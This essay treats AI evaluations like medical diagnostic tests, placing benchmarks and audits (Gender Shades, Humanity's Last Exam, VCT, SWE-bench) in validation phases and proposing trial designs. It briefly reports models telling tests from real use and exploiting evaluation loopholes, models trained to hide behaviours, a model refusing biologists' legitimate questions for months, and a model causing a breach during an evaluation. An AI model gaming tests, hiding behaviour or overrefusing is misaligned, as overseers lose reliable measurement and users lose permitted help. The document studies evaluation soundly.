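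### Companies named in an audit and companies left out

An older study did have a comparison group. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran an audit called Gender Shades, which tested commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru shared the results privately with the companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

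In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same three products and on two from companies the audit had not named. They published the comparison in 2019.

| Company | Named in the audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | No test | 6.6% |
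| Amazon | No | No test | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the other two within about 190. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. In August 2018, Kairos and Amazon, which the audit had not named, misclassified 22.5% and 31.4% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

These figures are what one would expect if public naming had pushed the companies to fix their products. The two unnamed companies performed in 2018 about as well as the named ones had a year earlier. The auditors had not given the photographs to any company, so no company could have raised its scores by training on them directly.

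However, it is weak as a controlled study. Nobody tested Kairos or Amazon in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. The researchers did not assign companies to the audit at random. They picked the first three partly for market share, and later added Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the audit. Kairos therefore knew about the findings even though the audit had not covered it, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups. The study also covered only five companies, and one of the two researchers was measuring the impact of her own earlier work.

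The study also cannot separate the effect of testing from the effect of publicity. The named companies got a private warning, then bad press, and they knew that their competitors could see the same results. A private evaluation might have achieved much less. The outcome was a lower error rate on the same test, which does not show that fewer people were harmed by facial analysis software.

### When the benefit is obvious

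Sackett and Haynes do not ask for a trial when the benefit of a test is self-evident, as with a diagnosis that leads to life-saving treatment. In April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release so that selected organisations could repair their own software first. This decision is perhaps the best candidate for the exception among AI evaluations.

In the medical case, doctors already know what happens to untreated patients and how well the treatment works. Claiming the same for Mythos Preview would require knowing several things.

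Testing can have led to a better outcome only if the evaluation changed the decision. It plausibly did, but this is hard to confirm, because Anthropic's engineers would almost certainly have noticed such an ability while using the model, even without the evaluation.

Holding the model back could have made a difference only if attackers were also unable to get the same help elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5 in exploiting flaws. If that is right, holding it back denied attackers some help for a few months, but the margin of error is large and the gap could be much shorter or longer.

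Then the defenders must have used that time to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. Organisations recorded many more serious flaws once the model was available, but recording a flaw does not repair it, and users often take months to install an update. Attackers can also study a published repair to work out what was wrong, then attack anyone who has not updated.

Finally, the restriction must have done less harm than it prevented. Giving the model to defenders limited the harm done by the restriction, though small companies that were not selected had to wait.

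The decision was probably a good one, but its benefit is not self-evident in Sackett and Haynes's sense, because nobody has measured how many attacks it prevented. The exception for self-evident benefits fits smaller cases better. If testers find that a customer service program reveals other customers' addresses on request, and the developer blocks this and confirms that the block works, the test was clearly worth running, even without a randomised trial.

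### How testing can do harm

A test can harm patients directly or through what people do in response to its result. In a trial that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues cite, people with lower back pain who were given an X-ray went on to report more pain and worse health than those who had only seen a doctor. The X-ray may have shown harmless irregularities that patients took for the cause of their pain.

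With AI evaluations, *false reassurance* is probably the most serious of these harms. People who trust a test tend to look less carefully themselves. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in a real clinic may be smaller. A developer's safety staff could likewise look less carefully at a model that has passed many tests.

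*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a broader version of this argument, claiming that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If evaluators have to show that a model is dangerous, a company may release any model for which they have not done so. Whether this happens depends on the rule attached to the test. Anthropic's policy of assuming a danger that it cannot rule out leaves the burden with the company, at least on paper. The argument is political and includes no measurement of the effect. An ordinary trial could not easily measure it either, because if researchers randomised releases within a single country, any shift in the burden of proof would affect both groups equally and not appear in the comparison.

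*False alarms* waste time and make a model less useful, as they did for the biologists whose questions Claude Fable 5 refused for two months. An evaluation can also find real faults that would never have mattered, the equivalent of overdiagnosis in medicine. Engineers who fix those faults have less time to fix others.

Changing a model to raise its score can also make the model worse. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI "judges" that grade the output of medical AI systems. In one study it cites, a change of instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence, as rated by the judge, by 24.7 percentage points, but also reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that once a team uses a test to decide what to change, the test has become part of the treatment, and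 the team needs a separate measure to find out whether the change helped.

*Delay* harms the people who would have benefited from the model in the meantime. The harm may be small for a slightly better writing assistant and large for a model that finds security flaws before attackers do.

Running the evaluation can itself be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes a security breach at Hugging Face that an OpenAI model caused during an evaluation in July 2026.

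A Phase IV study would count all of these harms along with the benefits, because it compares everything that happens to the tested and untested groups. An accuracy study can count false alarms and missed cases, but it can't measure their consequences.

### Studies that evaluators could run

No published trial appears to have randomised AI evaluations and measured the outcomes. Four designs seem feasible, though none of them is easy.

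| Design | What varies | Outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra testing | Which releases get an additional evaluation | Serious faults that surface after release | Too few releases |
| Random disclosure | When the developer learns of each finding | Whether the fault is gone by a fixed date | Evaluators cannot withhold severe findings |
| Staggered introduction | When each company or product joins a testing scheme | Faults before and after joining | Too few companies, and models that change quickly |
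| Before-and-after comparison | Nothing at random | Trend in faults before and after a scheme begins | Other causes of change |

**Random extra testing** is closest to the Basel trial. Every release gets the developer's usual tests, and a random half also gets, for example, two weeks with an outside team. This is fairly easy to justify because no release gets less testing than usual. Rodger and colleagues require *equipoise*, meaning that researchers may not assign patients to a test they know to be inferior. Researchers could honestly say they don't know whether the extra two weeks do more good than the delay does harm. They should draw lots only after the developer has committed to a release candidate. Otherwise a developer might hold back its riskier models until it knew they would avoid the extra tests.

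Such a trial is difficult because it needs many releases. Suppose 10% of releases led to a serious incident with the usual tests and 7% with the extra ones. A trial would need about 1,350 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues warn that trials of tests often need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments, because only a few of the people tested end up with different care. Severe harms such as epidemics are far rarer than 10%, so no trial of this kind could measure them.

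Researchers would therefore need a more common outcome. One option, modelled on interval cancers, is the "interval fault", a serious fault discovered after a model has passed its tests and before the next version replaces it. By Farber and colleagues' reasoning, if the extra testing finds more faults before release and fewer surface afterwards, it is catching faults that matter. If it finds more but just as many surface afterwards, most of the additional findings are probably trivial. An independent team would have to search for faults equally hard in both groups after release, without knowing which models had received the extra tests. Otherwise, a company with better monitoring would appear to have worse models.

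**Random disclosure** needs fewer cases because it randomises findings instead of releases. Rodger and colleagues describe a medical design in which each patient has two tests and the doctor sees only one result, chosen at random. An outside team could evaluate every release, tell the developer about a random half of the faults immediately, and report the rest three months later. If developers fixed 50% of the faults they heard about and 20% of the others, about 40 findings in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The Belfer researchers counted 211 adverse findings in three and a half years. At that rate, a trial could collect the 80 it needs in about 16 months.

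This trial would improve on Raji and Buolamwini's comparison by adding a baseline and random assignment and avoiding publicity. It would measure only whether results lead to safeguards. No responsible evaluator would withhold a finding that a model helps people make weapons, so the trial would have to exclude the most serious faults and study moderately serious ones, such as lying about tools. Developers might respond differently to the most serious faults. Fixing a disclosed fault may also remove a related fault that wasn't disclosed, which would make disclosure look less useful than it is.

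**Staggered introduction** suits a scheme that will eventually cover everyone. Researchers randomise the order in which participants join, and compare those already in the scheme with those still waiting. Sánchez describes a trial of this type in which four stroke centres introduced automatic detection of blocked brain arteries together with a messaging system for staff. Treatment started about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was large enough to measure time to treatment but not how well patients recovered.

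The expansion of outside testing is an opportunity for such a study. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. But if all three companies joined at once, nobody could separate the effect of the testing from the effects of other changes that month.

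Three companies are not enough, however. They can join in only six orders, so even a perfect pattern, in which faults fell at each company just as it joined, would arise by chance one time in six. Five companies can join in 120 orders, which is workable if the effect is large. Researchers could also randomise within companies, for example by product or by type of evaluation, but a team may apply what it learns to all of its company's products. Models also change so much within a few months that later releases may not resemble earlier ones.

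Where companies refuse to randomise, researchers can instead compare outcomes before and after a change. Farber and colleagues recommend an interrupted time series, in which researchers use many measurements to establish the trend before the change and then check whether it shifts afterwards. This is better than comparing a single year with the next. But if a company strengthened its safeguards and hired outside evaluators in the same month, perhaps because of the same scandal, researchers could not use the series to separate the effects of the two.

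All four designs depend on companies' cooperation. A company would have to let outsiders decide when it receives a warning, count its faults after release and publish the result even if it was embarrassing. A regulator or an industry body could make this a condition of taking part. This would be easiest before the scheme starts, while there are still untested releases to compare.

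## Which phase has an evaluation reached? A procedure and its results

Hardly any AI evaluation has come close to a trial that compares testing with not testing. A reader can find out which phase an evaluation has reached by checking the report that presents it for five things, in this order.

1. Does it name a target condition that a high-scoring model could lack? "Can do a company's routine programming" is such a condition. "Is good at hard questions" is not, because a high score establishes it by definition.
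2. Is there a reference standard beyond the test's own scoring? An answer key is part of the test, and so is a second model that grades the answers.
3. Did the researchers know beforehand which models or outputs had the condition, or did they draw doubtful ones from real use?
4. Did they fix the cut-off, the instructions and the scoring rule before they saw any results?
5. Did anyone compare what happens when somebody runs the test with what happens when nobody does?

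| What the report contains | Phase |
|---|---|
| A score, with no target condition or no reference standard | No phase yet |
| Typical scores of known cases and known non-cases | Phase I |
| How likely known cases are at each score, or above and below a cut-off | Phase II |
| Scores and a reference standard for doubtful cases from real use | Phase III |
| Outcomes with the test and without it | Phase IV |

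A study stays in its phase but counts as partial if the researchers chose the cut-off after the fact, checked only the passes, or judged the outcomes with the test's own grader.

The phase describes the kind of study, not how well the test did in it. BNP had a Phase III study among general practitioners' patients, which showed that the test was of little use there. A phase also applies to only one use of a test, so a benchmark can have Phase III evidence for choosing a programming assistant and none for other uses. "No phase yet" means only that nobody has checked, and the test may still be excellent.

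Reports most often appear to have a reference standard when they have none. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's HealthBench, in which GPT-4.1 grades medical answers against criteria that doctors wrote. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. On 5,105 judgements of whether an answer was factually accurate, GPT-4.1 and two doctors all agreed 66% of the time. The same labels would fit either a grader that was always right or one that was right 66% of the time while the doctors were right 88% of the time. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth, because the data consist only of opinions.

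### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is one of the best-known capability benchmarks, and its top score rose from 8% in early 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models already scored over 90% on older academic tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

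Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before they could submit it. An exact-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one got it right. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions met this standard and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later paid for reports of errors, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search. After these checks, they estimate that experts still dispute 15.4% of the public answers. In a subset on biology, chemistry and health, the figure is about 18%.

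| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | Early 2025 | 8.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | 74.2% |

The early scores come from Phan and colleagues and the latest from Anthropic. R&D World (2026) collected the others from the developers' own documents.

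The 8% and 74.2% scores are not directly comparable, because only the later model had tools. Mythos Preview's tools included web search and code execution, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and used a second model to check the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found the answers online. Tools added between 5 and 11 points for the three models scored both with and without them, so they explain only a small part of the rise. Without tools, the best score still rose from 8% to 59% in about a year and a half.

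The starting point is too low, though, because OpenAI's o1 was one of the models contributors used to filter the questions. Its 8% mostly shows how often it could answer a question it had already got wrong once. In most of the 70,000 attempts, the models answered well enough to keep the question out. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero mean little. o3-mini, which played no part in the filtering, got 13.4% on the text-only questions, compared with 7.8% for o1.

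A model that got every undisputed question right and every disputed one wrong would score about 85%, so 74.2% may be only about ten points below the practical maximum. The total score also depends heavily on mathematics, which makes up 45% of the text-only questions according to *ReThinker* (2026), so a model that improved only at mathematics could raise its score substantially.

The score also depends on the unit tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in independent tests while refusing 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it was right on 58% of the questions it did answer, close to the 59% for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE also gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure,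 though a customer might much prefer one that admits it doesn't know.

Phan and colleagues define the target condition as expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, and add that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. That claim is appropriately modest, but the condition is nearly the same thing as the test, so it gives little to check the scores against. They also keep a private set of questions to detect models that have memorised the public ones, but any other flaws in the exam are probably in both sets.

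Phan and colleagues report no scores for people, so they do not compare known experts with known non-experts. *ReThinker* gives human experts an average of over 90%, but that figure does not appear in Phan and colleagues' paper and is hard to reconcile with their estimate that experts dispute 15% of the answers. Phan and colleagues also do not compare scores with how useful a model's answers are to anyone outside the exam.

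HLE therefore has not yet reached any phase as a test of whether a model can do an expert's work. Its scores separate weak models from strong ones, which is Phase I evidence that it measures general ability, but nearly any hard test would also separate them. In a proper Phase I study, which would be fairly cheap, specialists would answer questions in their own fields, and graduates in other fields would answer the same questions with a web search. A Phase III study would take longer. Researchers could write down factual questions that come up in their own work, ask models with a range of HLE scores, and check the models' answers after finding the answers independently.

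Another option is to compare a benchmark with other benchmarks, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does for 56 of them. A test of reasoning should correlate more with other tests of reasoning than with tests of something else, so this comparison can expose a test with a misleading name. But two academic exams can correlate perfectly and both be poor measures of research ability, so other benchmarks are not a reference standard for research ability.

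### Where the other studies stand

The same procedure gives these results for HLE and the main AI studies in the earlier sections.

| Evaluation | What researchers compared it with | Phase reached | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own answer key | None yet | Scores of experts and non-experts |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Virologists and novices | I | The same comparison on questions that nobody had filtered |
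| VCT | Novices' answers to its own questions, with and without AI | None yet | An outcome outside the test |
| VCT | Novices' success in a laboratory | Partial III | Low-scoring models, and models known to be dangerous |
| Reflection AI's refusal test | Model versions before and after safety training | I | Behaviour outside the test |
| AuditBench investigations | Models trained to hide a behaviour | Partial II | Models with nothing to hide |
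| SWE-bench Verified | Maintainers' decisions | Partial III | A random sample of failures, and new problems |
| OpenAI's deployment simulation | Flagged replies after release | Partial III | A check of the replies that the grader did not flag |
| MedQA | Decisions by people using a chatbot | Partial III | Real patients, and many more models |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks | The trend among earlier models | None yet | Evidence of how well the models exploit flaws in real use |
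| Gender Shades audit | Later error rates at named and unnamed companies | Partial IV | An earlier test of the unnamed companies, and random assignment |

Epoch AI's count of recorded software flaws does not support its index, which is about exploiting flaws rather than finding them. The Belfer Center's study of companies' responses covers one step toward a Phase IV result, but it is not in the table because it had no comparison group.

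None of these evaluations has a complete Phase III or Phase IV study. Coding, medical and behaviour tests have got furthest, because a person can judge whether a piece of code, a patient's decision or a reply was acceptable. The biology laboratory trial covered only high-scoring models, so a developer cannot use it to decide how far to trust a low score. No study of a dangerous-capability evaluation has measured whether running it reduces harm.

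The table probably makes AI evaluations look better than they are, because in most of its cases somebody tried to check a test against something else. The typical benchmark is more likely to resemble HLE. If so, most capability benchmarks are at Phase I or have not reached it, and surveys of the field should show this.

### What surveys of benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey. Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They studied construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

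| Feature of the paper | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Makes a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

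More than three quarters of the papers define what they measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. The 53.4% is less encouraging than it sounds because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, without comparing the test with a reference standard.

A human baseline can contribute to a Phase I study only if the paper also tests people who lack the ability, and two thirds of the papers have no human baseline. The 31.2% is an upper limit on the share of papers with anything like Phase III evidence. The real share is probably much lower, because a paper can count toward the 31.2% even if nobody checked its scores against outcomes in real use.

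How benchmark makers choose questions also limits what a score can predict. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on data that was easy to get. Bean, Kearns and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. In diagnostic terms, the exam has an easy spectrum because it uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

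These findings fit the general placement, with some reservations. The survey ends in 2024 and covers conference papers, so it leaves out most of the dangerous-capability evaluations that developers run themselves. It also counts only what a benchmark's makers reported, so it would miss METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, which came out years after the original benchmark. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

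One would most expect to find real outcomes in medicine, since hospitals record them anyway. Kaul and Khurshid started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Of these, 789 involved choosing a treatment, and 180 of those focused on treatment and could be reused as benchmarks. Only 16 of the 180 took their correct answers from what had happened to real patients. The others used sources such as guidelines or doctors' opinions.

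The pass rate is better calculated as 16 out of 180, or 9%, than as 16 out of 4,609, because most of the 4,609 evaluations were about other tasks, such as diagnosis. Even the 16 that passed may not have reached Phase III. An answer key based on which drug helped a real patient is better than one based on a guideline, but somebody still has to find out whether doctors who use a high-scoring model choose better treatments.

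An answer key based on documents can also be plainly wrong. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question about a real patient whose inflamed pancreas recovered on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They then ran it through the automatic checks that one benchmark uses to confirm its answers against official drug labels. The checks accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer, because labels do not cover unapproved uses. This was one question, chosen to make the checks fail, so it does not show how common such errors are. (The benchmark in question also has pharmacists verify its answers.)

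*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks against a checklist. Of these, 98% stated their objectives, but 88% did not address the risk that models had already seen the questions, and 66% were not diverse or representative enough. A language model scored the benchmarks first, and three researchers corrected its scores. The checklist is stricter than the phases in some ways. For example, it marks a benchmark down for not using standard medical codes, which has little to do with whether the benchmark's scores predict anything.

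These three surveys contain little about dangerous capabilities. The broadest source on those is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. It concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. It also reports that several companies, not only Anthropic, added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

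The report does not count validation studies, so it cannot confirm that almost none are at Phase IV. But it supports the view that low scores need checking more than they used to.

### Benchmarks meant only to rank models

Benchmark makers might object that they never claimed to detect anything. They want to rank models, which requires a scoring rule but no target condition.

This is correct as long as the ranking is only about the test, since "model A answered more of these questions than model B" needs no validation. But people use rankings to choose a model, and they then assume that the higher-ranked model will do their work better. That assumption is a target condition, even though it concerns two models rather than one.

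Ranking models requires less evidence than setting a cut-off. If an automatic grader overstated every model's success by the same 24 points, the models would still be in the right order. Researchers would only need to check how often the higher-scoring model in a pair also performs better in use.

They would have to check that the benchmark orders models correctly in the pairs people really choose between, because the spectrum problem applies here too. Suppose a benchmark covers ten models, which make 45 pairs, and gets the order right in 40 of them, or 89% (an invented result). A customer is probably choosing among the top four, which make only six pairs, and the benchmark might have got just three of those right, no better than tossing a coin.

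The order of models near the top of HLE can be unreliable. Without tools, Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview, but with tools it scored 0.2 points lower. With 2,500 questions, the sampling error on each score is about one point, so neither difference is good evidence that one model is better than the other.

The order also depends on what the ranking measures. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 on an intelligence index and last of 73 on cost, at $26.54 per task. A company with thousands of simple tasks might do best with a model in the middle of the intelligence ranking.

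### New models and old validation studies

The other, more practical objection is that Phase III studies aren't worth paying for because their evidence is out of date when it is published. A study can take a year, and by the time it comes out, developers have replaced the models in it.

There is good evidence that AI research lags behind the best available models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers published since 2022 that evaluate language models. They compared the models tested in 12,668 of these papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. They measured the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about four points a year.

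The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for most papers, because only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave one. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates tend to be too late, or researchers who report dates also tend to use newer models.

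Readers often cannot tell that a result is old. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models studied. Among full texts on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21% report whether it was on. Some of the old conclusions may still hold. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the evaluations with newer models, and they stress that how far a model was behind the best one does not measure how wrong a conclusion about it is.

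Their audit is mainly about claims that AI cannot do something, which a better model can quickly overturn. A validation study instead examines how scores relate to outcomes, and that relation can still hold after the models in the study are replaced. For example, the finding that people leave out symptoms when they talk to a chatbot is partly about people, and METR's finding that automatic tests miss badly written code is partly about the tests, which stay the same when a new model arrives.

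The relation can still change, and faster than in medicine. A new patient's heart releases BNP for the same reasons as the last patient's, whereas a new model may have trained on the benchmark or learned to recognise it. So the objection is right that nobody should assume an old validation study applies to a new model. The old study was still worth doing, because repeating a study takes much less work than designing the first one.

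A company that has already recruited reviewers and written its rules could check a small sample at each release. Suppose that last time, reviewers accepted half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. If they look at 50 passing changes from the new model, they will usually notice a drop to 30%, but not a drop to 45%. They should also look at some changes that failed, because a better model may write good code that fails the old tests.

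Researchers can also plan for models being replaced by including models of very different ages and abilities in the first study. If the same score goes with the same outcomes for all of them, researchers have some reason to expect this to hold for the next model. If the relation changes from one generation to the next, they at least know that it may not hold. Readers also need to know exactly what the researchers tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist for this purpose, and stating the date, the model version and the settings would take almost no effort.
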